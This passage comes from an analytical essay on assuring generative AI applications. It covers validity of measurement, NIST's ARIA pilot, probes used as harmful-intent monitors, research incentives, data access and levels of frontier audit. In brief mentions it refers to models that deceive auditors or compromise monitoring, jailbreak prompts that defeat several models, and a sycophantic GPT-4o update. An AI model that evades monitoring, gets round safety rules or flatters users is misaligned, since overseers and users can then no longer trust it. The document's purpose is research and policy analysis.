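- Discriminant validity is whether the results differ from measures of other things. The failure rate shouldn't simply follow the length of the summary.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the results confirm what people already know. If long stays with messy records are known to cause more errors, they should have a higher rate.
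- Predictive validity is whether the results predict something outside the test. Summaries that fail should lead to more calls from family doctors and more corrected prescriptions.
- Consequential validity is about the effects of measuring. If the hospital rewards a low rate, developers might make the summaries so vague that no record could contradict them.

Predictive validity is probably the most valuable of these to an assurer because it connects the score to harm, but it is hard to check before the application is in use.

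The main benefit of separating the levels is that people who can't read code can argue about the definition. Wallach and colleagues contrast this with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both go almost straight from a general definition to labels by crowdworkers, who must decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Researchers then can't tell whether a strange score reflects the model's behaviour or the labellers' different ideas of what a stereotype is.

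Wallach and colleagues do not test whether evaluators who use the framework get better measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover how to carry out the measurement or what to decide based on the result, so the hospital would still have to decide whether 2% is acceptable.

Defining a concept carefully also takes a lot of work. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that work by having OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One expert for each concept scored the definitions from 1 to 5. For digital empathy, the definition from a single prompt scored 4 for clarity, the one from a more elaborate system of AI agents scored 1, and the researchers' restatement of a published human definition scored 2. For hate-based rhetoric, all three scored 1.

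The scores come from only two experts, both co-authors, so they can't settle the matter, but they give a hospital little reason to leave the definition to a model. The low scores for the published definitions are also a warning, though the researchers had put those definitions into a format that their authors never intended.

### Lessons from cars and medicines

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from industries with established safety tests.

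Measures must track real-world performance both before and after release. Americans' reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines helped reveal a risk of heart inflammation, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Trials before approval can easily miss such effects. If none of the 20,000 vaccinated people in a trial had a particular side effect, the 3/n rule would only give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on its rate.

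Generative AI lags behind on this. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations considered how people interact with the AI, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are nearly three years old, and researchers have since run several large trials with users.

The second lesson is to keep refining the measures. Car safety work focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on seat belts and "crashworthiness", and later also on pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if users often misunderstand generated code that works, an AI company could add a test of how easy the code is to read.

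The third lesson is to build institutions and norms, such as agencies that set standards and collect reports. In support of the standards and monitoring introduced by a 1966 law, Weidinger and colleagues cite an official estimate that 613,501 lives were saved on American roads between 1960 and 2012. But better measurement was only part of the reason, since manufacturers also had to build safer cars and regulators could force recalls. A more modest example, from AI itself, is the model card, a short document about a model whose template includes results by demographic group. Weidinger and colleagues credit model cards with making such reporting more common.

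They accept that generative AI is harder to test than a car because developers deliberately leave its uses open. This is less of a problem for a single application. A hospital's summariser, for example, has a known purpose, known users and a record of its inputs, so it is more like a car or a medicine than the underlying model is.

### Field testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to put some of these ideas into practice in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or help plan trips.

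NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks claimed abilities, and in the pilot this was done by sending the application a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make the application fail. Field testing looks for good and bad effects in regular use. Field testers in the pilot got a general goal, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

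NIST (2025) counted two kinds of failure in what it calls guardrails: releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information. Annotators read 508 conversations, and their labels and the testers' answers went into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST gives three examples:

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
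| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Comparing results within a column is more informative. Fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television guide look safer than the tests with people did, but they made the meal planner look much riskier. This may be because the meal planner's fixed prompts were odd. One asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", while field testers asked for meals they might want to eat.

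Field testing also revealed a problem that counting leaks would not have shown. Field testers gave the television guide the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but only middling scores for being helpful, complete and satisfying. It may have kept the plots secret by telling people too little.

In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level can't hide a bad one at another. But the field-testing score is roughly the mean of the annotators' and users' scores, so a good score from one group can still hide a bad one from the other.

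The annotators found the guardrails hard to judge. In 741 judgments on whether the application violated one, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times. NIST also gives results it calls calibrated, presumably from after the annotators agreed on how to apply the question. These include 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The second set is smaller and may cover different conversations, so we can't attribute the whole difference to calibration. Still, the gap is a good reason to settle definitions before counting failures.

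The pilot provides little evidence about the applications themselves. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains how the scores work, mentions only 19 field testers and says the results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The tasks are also stand-ins. NIST uses television spoilers to represent private or dangerous information, but an application that protects a plot twist may not protect a patient's diagnosis. Somebody would have to test that link, as with any benchmark.

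ARIA is not meant to certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Later rounds are supposed to let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

### Testing a method against a simple baseline

Researchers can apply the same discipline to their methods before anyone builds a product on them. Google DeepMind did this with sparse autoencoders, a method for interpreting what happens inside a language model.

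People can't read a model's activations, h, directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite them as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most f values to zero, so only a few features describe any one input. Researchers hope many features match ideas people recognise, such as a request for something dangerous.

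A linear probe is much simpler and needs no dictionary of features. Researchers take the activations h for prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for the harmful ones.

In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In 2025 the team tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

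*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The two studies share researchers, so they are not fully independent, but a team has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own main project.

These comparisons came late because researchers had been using other measures of success. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, most studies had judged sparse autoencoders by proxies such as reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original activations and those rebuilt from the features. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations well and still not help find harmful prompts.

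The method may still be useful for other tasks, which Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out. Researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders help to steer a model's output. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title says that simple baselines steer better, and a reply whose title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

The comparison with a simpler method is the useful part for an assurer. A hospital offered a monitor built on interpretability research should ask how much more it catches than a linear probe trained on the same examples. The same question would have helped in judging likelihood as an alarm, since file size worked nearly as well in some tests.

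### Cost, comparison and progress

Researchers have good reasons to prefer shared benchmarks to tests made for one application, the most obvious being the time and money such tests take. Many deployers could spend the 30 to 150 hours that the hospital and anti-money-laundering tests in Singapore took, but few could run a randomised trial with thousands of patients.

Shared benchmarks can also be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. But anybody can use the results. If 1,000 deployers did, the fees would come to $38 each, whereas every deployer pays the full cost of its own test.

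Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the expense should be compared with the cost of the harm that better evaluation prevents. This is right in principle, but they have no estimate of how much harm their method would prevent. They also suggest saving money with simulated users, as long as researchers first check these against real ones. The Oxford trial's simulated patients show why this check matters.

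Sharing part of the work seems more promising. A medical college could write one definition of hallucination in discharge summaries, with guidelines for marking hallucinations, and each hospital could apply it to a sample of its own records. Wallach and colleagues would still want each hospital to check that the measure is valid there. But using a shared definition should take each hospital less time than starting from nothing, and the results would be easier to compare.

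The other common objection is that results are hard to compare, and NIST's warning about its own scores shows that the problem is real. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that evaluations become easier to compare if everybody states the amount, concept, instances and population. Suppose one hospital reports that 2% of its summaries fail and another reports 4%. If both used the same definition and marking, and the second has more patients on many medicines, a statistician can adjust for that difference. If only one hospital counted wrong dates as failures, adjusting for the patient mix won't make the figures comparable.

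A buyer may not need a public comparison. A hospital choosing between two products can run both on the same 200 records and have the same doctors mark the results. Public benchmarks are more useful for drawing up the shortlist, since nobody can test every product this way.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's website, recommends balancing standardisation with customisation. A NIST official told GovCIO Media much the same. Neither gives data on how much of each to use.

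Shared benchmarks have plausibly driven progress, and even critics accept that they have. Weidinger and colleagues credit benchmarks with getting researchers to pursue common goals, and Mondal and Bhardwaj call them central to the progress of generative AI. But neither team tries to show how much of the progress is due to benchmarks, which would be difficult without a similar field that had none. *Measuring what Matters* offers a little evidence. It reports that researchers classified models' mistakes on GSM8K and used the results to guide improvements. The lower scores on new questions suggest that some of the apparent progress was memorisation.

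Even if benchmarks deserve most of the credit for improvements in models, they don't necessarily support claims about an application. If one summariser misses fewer findings than another on public reports, it will probably miss fewer at the hospital too, so a researcher can use the comparison to choose which design to develop further. But the hospital can't learn from it whether the better summariser misses a critical finding in 1 report out of 1,000 or in 1 out of 50.

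## Incentives, access and money, with proposals to change them

A study of hallucination in one hospital's discharge summaries would take many hours of doctors' time and cover only one product. University researchers have had little reason to do such work, because conferences tend to reward new methods over careful tests of existing products. Companies also hold most of the records that show how their products behave in use. The outside organisations that could examine those products are small, and some depend on the companies for money.

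### Rewards for new methods

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and papers at the leading ones count heavily when universities and companies hire. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) examined 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 148 contained experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from.

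Researchers had competed for years on two datasets popular at the time, one describing irises and the other mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Wagstaff points out that 80% accuracy might be enough for identifying irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. Averaging accuracy over both datasets hides this difference.

She divides a research project into three stages. Researchers first find a problem and collect data, then choose a method and run experiments, and finally interpret the results with experts and persuade people to use the method. She argues that the field treated only the middle stage as publishable. By that standard, researchers could publish a summarisation method that raises ROUGE by two points, but not a check of whether ROUGE tracks the findings doctors care about. She objects to new algorithms with no connection to real use,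 but not to theory, which she thinks real problems can inspire as much as they inspire applied work.

Twelve years later, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, made much the same complaint. They list four criticisms that reviewers often make of applied papers, all of which a study of the hospital's summariser could expect:

- It uses unfamiliar benchmarks, because no standard dataset resembles the hospital's reports.
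- It has limited applicability, as if health care were a niche.
- The method is too simple, even if it beats a complicated one.
- The method isn't innovative. Some reviewers reason that if it worked so well, somebody would already have done it.

Rolnick and colleagues accept that some applied papers are too narrow for a machine learning conference. For the rest, they want reviewers to treat a new task or a new combination of known methods as original, and to accept unfamiliar datasets if the paper documents them well. They also want some reviewers of each applied paper to know the field of application. Matching reviewers to papers by keyword is unreliable here because "forests", for example, may mean trees or a statistical method.

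Neither paper shows how often reviewers reject good applied work for bad reasons. Wagstaff counted only the papers a conference published, not those it rejected, and Rolnick and colleagues rely largely on experience. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) lists novelty as the sixth most common value in influential machine learning papers and describes the research as rather removed from real use, but the values authors emphasise are only indirect evidence of what reviewers reward.

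### What ICLR's reviews show

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews and decisions, so researchers can check more directly what gets papers accepted. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) studied more than 28,000 submissions and found that clear writing, early submission and resolving reviewers' disagreements were also associated with acceptance. These correlations suggest that novelty isn't the only factor, but good researchers may simply write better.

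*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for building 3D scenes from photographs. Among applied topics, medical imaging was clearly below average and robot manipulation was clearly above it.

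How fashionable a topic is seems to affect acceptance at least as much as whether it is theoretical or applied. In 2026 ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers on ten fast-growing topics and 24.6% on ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, compared with 28.5% overall. Two of the fast-growing topics matter to assurers, and both were slightly above the overall rate, with 29.1% for LLM judges and 28.7% for reducing hallucination. Two mathematical topics did better, which gives the complaint a little support. The rates were 34.9% for gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, and 32.9% for bandits, a theory of learning by trial and error.

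Differences in acceptance rates between topics don't prove unfairness, because papers on some topics may be better. Xu and colleagues therefore compared papers with the same average reviewer score. At a score of about 5, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful had 6.6%. But the comparison pools six years in which the score needed for acceptance fell, so a topic that grew mainly in 2026 will look favoured.

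In 2026 alone, acceptance rates at that score typically differed by about 6 percentage points between two topics, and the spread from the 10th to the 90th percentile of topics was about 15 points. Much of that could be chance. If every topic had 75 papers at that score and the same true acceptance rate of 50%, sampling alone would produce a spread of about 15 points. A joint test across all topics still found differences that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.018), so topic probably does matter. Xu and colleagues did not directly compare applied with theoretical papers, and they caution that area chairs, who make the decisions, may have good reasons for them that the scores don't capture.

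### New tracks at conferences

The conferences have responded to some of these complaints. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, set up a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because, it says, such work often did not fit among papers on algorithms. It renamed this the Evaluations & Datasets Track for 2026. Its call for papers now defines evaluation to include auditing and stress-testing systems throughout their lifecycle, and its guidance for authors welcomes negative results, including failures of AI systems in deployment.

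NeurIPS (2026) also asks authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types. These include "Use-Inspired", for work designed around a specific real-world need, and "Negative Results". Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently. One example of use-inspired work is a paper on estimating forest height. Its core models weren't new, but it analysed what made the data special and introduced a new loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Some technical novelty apparently still helps a use-inspired paper. A plain test of an existing summariser would probably fit better under evaluations. ICML lists application-driven machine learning among its 2026 topics, with health care as an example.

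There is some evidence that matching reviewers to kinds of contribution helps papers outside the mainstream. Xu and colleagues report that the organisers of ACL, a language-processing conference, did this in 2023. An earlier disadvantage for such papers did not persist, and the remaining difference was in their favour. There was no comparison group, so we can't be sure that the matching was responsible.

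Labels can also change where authors send their work without changing the work itself. Xu and colleagues take seriously the objection that researchers will relabel papers to suit whichever area is easiest. NeurIPS forbids changing a paper's type after submission, but authors can still choose it strategically. A separate track may also carry less prestige than the main one, which would still give young researchers a reason to avoid it.

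The 2026 conference is the first to use the contribution types, so nobody yet knows whether they change what people study. Academics can already publish work aimed at assurance in other venues. For example, Kim and colleagues presented their framework at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in June 2026. It includes interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. Six expert interviews and two trials are a small test, but an assurer could use the materials now.

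### Who holds the deployment data

Researchers need access to data as well as receptive conferences. Strauss and colleagues list what AI companies have and outsiders lack: records of users' conversations, incident reports, the data used to adjust models, and internal measurements of safety and reliability. Outsiders mostly study incidents that reach the press, or collections of conversations that are old or heavily aggregated. Academic partnerships often restrict access and let the company approve what researchers publish.

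Companies have understandable reasons to keep their logs secret. Logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which a claimant's lawyers could use in court, and competitors could learn from them. Strauss and colleagues call this secrecy economically rational, so they don't expect companies to end it out of goodwill.

They propose a tiered system for high-risk applications. Companies would supply three streams of data through a secure connection:

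1. Event logs would summarise what the application did, with mathematical protection for users' privacy.
2. Traces would record inputs, outputs and the steps between them, including when a filter stepped in.
3. Manifests would list the model's version, training methods and known limitations.

Verified academics would get capped samples. Accredited auditors would get deeper access under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could compel companies to hand over more. A researcher with both traces and manifests could check whether a summariser began missing more findings after its supplier changed the model.

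The privacy protection for the event logs is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one person's records. For every possible result R, the method guarantees:

Pr(R from D) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R from D′)

With a small ε, nobody can learn much about a person from the result, because it would have been nearly as likely without that person's records. For a simple count in which each person appears at most once, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. If ε is 0.1, including one person makes a result at most about 11% more likely, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

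That much noise is harmless in a count of 12,000 complaints, but it would swamp a count of 12 missed critical findings in the hospital's logs. Raising ε to 1 cuts the noise to about 1.4 but allows one person's data to make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Strong privacy protection therefore most distorts the counts of rare failures, which are the counts an assurer needs.

The cap on samples causes a similar problem. If a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains no failures, the 3/n rule only lets researchers conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Researchers could still find new kinds of failure in a sample of that size, and this may be its best use. They would also need some say in how the company draws the sample, since a company that chooses the conversations can leave out embarrassing ones.

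Traces are more informative than event logs but harder to share. A doctor's question may identify a patient even without a name, and a trace may contain the application's confidential instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to give auditors access while protecting such information. Auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, or run tests in a secure environment that also prevents the company from watching. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

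Strauss and colleagues compare their proposal to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. The law protects banks that report in good faith from civil claims and penalises those that don't report. Because the reports are confidential and go to a government agency, the comparison is a good argument for the proposal's regulator tier but not for its academic tier. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for academic access because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with vetted researchers, but that requirement doesn't cover a hospital's summariser.

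I think the proposal also focuses too much on the AI companies. Deployers often have their own logs, and a hospital, unlike the model's supplier, knows what happened to the patient afterwards. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya let researchers test a tool on real visits without any new disclosure law. Privacy rules still apply to such partnerships, but a university could start one with a single willing hospital. Studying how millions of people use a general chatbot would still require the company's records.

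### Safe harbours and reports of flaws

Outsiders can test a public product without access to company logs, but they may break its terms of use. A researcher who tries to get dangerous dosage advice from a chatbot looks much like an attacker, and the company may close the account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and would not suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

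It is difficult to decide who counts as acting in good faith. A company could exclude its critics if it made the decision itself, but attackers could claim the protection if it were open to anybody. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that companies could offer an appeal when they suspend an account.

Strauss and colleagues want safe harbours for companies as well, to encourage them to share data. But a company that discloses a harm should still be liable for causing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that avoid such a gap in liability and cover only auditors who follow established good practice. A narrow safe harbour for companies might stop claimants from using the act of disclosure against a company but still let them claim for the harm.

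Reporting a flaw to only one company is of limited use, because a prompt that defeats one model's safety rules often works on others, and the fault may be in a shared component. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security bugs, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. Computer security has worked roughly this way for decades. AI flaws are harder to report in one respect, because a model may give a bad answer in only 1 run out of 50, while a fault in ordinary software usually appears every time. A useful report would have to include how often the failure occurs and on which version.

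Companies can adopt most of this without legislation. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps policymakers and developers should take. Anyone relying on a company's promise also has to trust the company not to change its terms.

### Computing power, people and grants

Companies have far more computing power than universities. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia AI chips, whereas xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 that year. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry also rose, from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 paper in Science by Nur Ahmed and colleagues.

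The shortage of chips matters less for assurance than one might conclude from these figures. Even if Isambard's chips were only as fast as the older ones that Stanford used for HELM, the whole machine could do those 20,000 hours of computing in under four hours. In the Singapore pilot, the hospital ran short of doctors' time to mark discharge summaries, not of chips, and a public supercomputer would not have fixed that. Universities do still need large computers to study how training affects a model.

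Public schemes differ in what they could do about this. The US National Science Foundation's pilot of a national AI research resource offers free computing and access to models, some of which companies donate. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an £8.5 million scheme for research on the wider effects of AI in use, with early grants of up to £200,000, which could pay for a good deal of expert marking. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon among the partners.

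Partnerships like this make public money go further, but they also involve companies in research that is supposed to be independent of them. Some critics have other funders. Foundations paid for Strauss and colleagues' study, for example. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluation organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They estimate that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, whereas METR, a well-known American non-profit, had between 21 and 50 employees.

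### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want far more of this outside scrutiny. They propose four levels of assurance for auditing companies that build frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the readiness dates are from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could miss | Cost | Ready |
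|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
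| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1 the auditor largely trusts what the company says. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

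The hospital would learn little about its summariser from an audit at any level, because auditors would examine the supplier's systems and practices, not the hospital's instructions, its search tool or its doctors' habits. But Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change. If the supplier replaced the model, the hospital would then learn that it had to repeat its tests.

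Many of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing auditing grow. But they also warn that small companies might drop products rather than pay for an audit, and that compulsory auditing could encourage cheap, superficial work.

### When the audited company pays

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment must not depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still be lenient for fear of losing future work or access. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to independence. This limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because so few companies build it. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees and no other business would get 20% of its income from each.

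Insurers, a regulator's fund, large business customers or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers have a financial interest in estimating risk accurately, but they mainly care about losses they would have to cover and may not look hard for harms that nobody can sue over. A levy avoids this problem, but somebody has to collect it and choose the auditors.

The best evidence I know of on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose work was randomly checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it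 doesn't show that the source of payment alone made the difference. Checking a factory's emissions is also simpler than checking a language model.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to audited companies paying their auditors, but they recommended no particular scheme. They would require somebody else to pay only from level 3, and nobody could yet carry out a level 3 audit when they wrote. The audits that are feasible now could therefore still have a conflict of interest.

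### Who would get access

Several new commitments and laws give outsiders more access to AI companies, but none of them opens deployment data to academics in general.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues' tiers | Academics, auditors and regulators | Proposal |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | External evaluators | Voluntary, binding on signatories |
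| European Commission's enforcement powers | Officials and experts they appoint | In force since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Pledges from September 2026 |
| Illinois audits | Auditors | From 2028 |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see decisions as they happen, which no published benchmark shows. But both promises are voluntary, and their value depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether the evaluators can publish criticism.

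The European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to supply information, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Academics might be among those experts, but they would be working for the Commission and couldn't freely publish what they saw. These powers also mainly concern models, so using them may reveal a dangerous capability but doesn't give anyone access to, for example, a hospital's records of what its summariser left out.

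Under the EU code of practice, signatories must get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that this condition could matter while there are so few qualified evaluators. The same shortage will affect audits in Illinois from 2028, although companies and auditors there have more time to prepare.

Giving only auditors and officials access to logs is easier to defend on privacy grounds than opening the logs to every university, but it hinders research. An auditor under a non-disclosure agreement may discover why a test fails to predict harm, and the academics who design the next test never hear about it. Auditors could publish general findings about methods without naming clients, much as the Singapore pilot did. Requiring this seems to me more achievable than giving academics access to raw conversations.

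### Did profit and fear of catastrophe set the agenda?

Strauss and colleagues blame the lack of research on deployment partly on commercial incentives and partly on "x-risk" ideology, their term for a concern with existential risks such as AI escaping human control. They argue that this ideology, in which the model itself is the source of danger, shaped the companies' research and then spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

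The commercial half of the argument is plausible. Companies have strong reasons not to publicise faults in their products, and Strauss and colleagues observe that the risks companies disclose are mostly about malicious users, seldom about the companies' own pursuit of profit. They also cite product decisions, such as Meta allowing its chatbots more explicit romantic role-play after families had sued another company, Character.ai, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But these decisions don't show why researchers chose their topics.

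The AI Disclosures Project thinks OpenAI rushed out the sycophantic GPT-4o update because of competition for market share. It also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI and thinks OpenAI made an honest technical mistake and cares more about useful answers than about keeping people hooked. Both explanations could be true, since rushing makes mistakes more likely.

The paper count can't show whether companies fund alignment research for profit or out of worry about catastrophe, because the research also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Profit gives companies a reason to study accuracy too, and they devoted a larger share of their papers to it than universities did. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet they also wrote little about the high-risk areas. Company profits can explain that only indirectly, through funding, careers or the data that companies withhold. Stanford's institute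 is an odd example of existential-risk thinking because it also houses the group behind HELM.

People who prioritize catastrophic risks would object to the word "ideology". Strauss and colleagues compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which infinite stakes outweigh even a tiny probability. But many of them don't think the probability is tiny. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Such surveys are weak evidence about the true risk, but the argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes, since even a 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths.

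They can also argue that ordinary failures get corrected. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the customer complains and the company pays. A society may not get a second chance after a catastrophe, so somebody has to do the research beforehand, without deployment data. Some of these dangers are also current. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were listing cyberattacks among the misuses that developers already had to prevent.

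This is a good argument for studying catastrophic risks, and for doing much of that work on models, since a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whatever product contains it. It is a weaker argument for neglecting deployment, because patients don't always discover that a summary left something out, so the correction that the argument relies on may never happen. The value of another paper also depends on how many already exist on its topic, and Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderation and filtering.

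The two kinds of research overlap more than the dispute suggests. Work on sycophancy came out of alignment research, and Strauss and colleagues themselves count it among the few company studies relevant to deployment. Many auditing proposals come from people concerned about catastrophe, but the risks Brundage and colleagues list include false medical information, buggy code and addiction to AI.

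## Whether the research is at fault: adoption and the case for theory

Assurers who complain that research on generative models gives them little to use are blaming the researchers. Defenders of the research can reply that companies neglect usable methods that already exist, that somebody has to study models in isolation, and that such work often becomes useful only after many years.

### Known methods, unused

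If companies don't apply the methods they already have, better research will not prevent many failures. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that established methods such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent incidents. Researchers had predicted some of the prominent incidents and known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone were not enough to make companies act. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of the document, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government institutes.

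The claim is plausible for some kinds of harm. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse comparatively mature, and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. However, they do not list or count preventable incidents, and they refer to "many" incidents in the executive summary but only "some" in the chapter on building systems.

Casper and Mindermann also accept that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability and that established methods can't estimate a model's worst-case risks with high confidence. So companies may be neglecting what researchers know about familiar abuses, while researchers still lack the methods an assurer needs for rare or unfamiliar failures.

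### What developers find difficult

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and used 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed 86 practitioners about the concerns, practices and difficulties that came up in the interviews.

The developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but often did little about it when choosing a model. One said that people who use Meta's models needn't think much about ethics. Testing ranged from asking a few randomly chosen questions to combining automatic metrics with human review. Collecting users' feedback about failures was among the least common practices, and about 13% of survey respondents never did it.

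Gao and colleagues conclude that research isn't reaching developers. In the survey, 86% agreed that unfamiliar techniques and terminology were a difficulty, and poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages for the highest average score. But 85% also agreed that they lacked suitable benchmarks, and 84% that existing methods were unreliable. Most of the listed difficulties got between 74% and 87% agreement, so the survey can't show which matters most.

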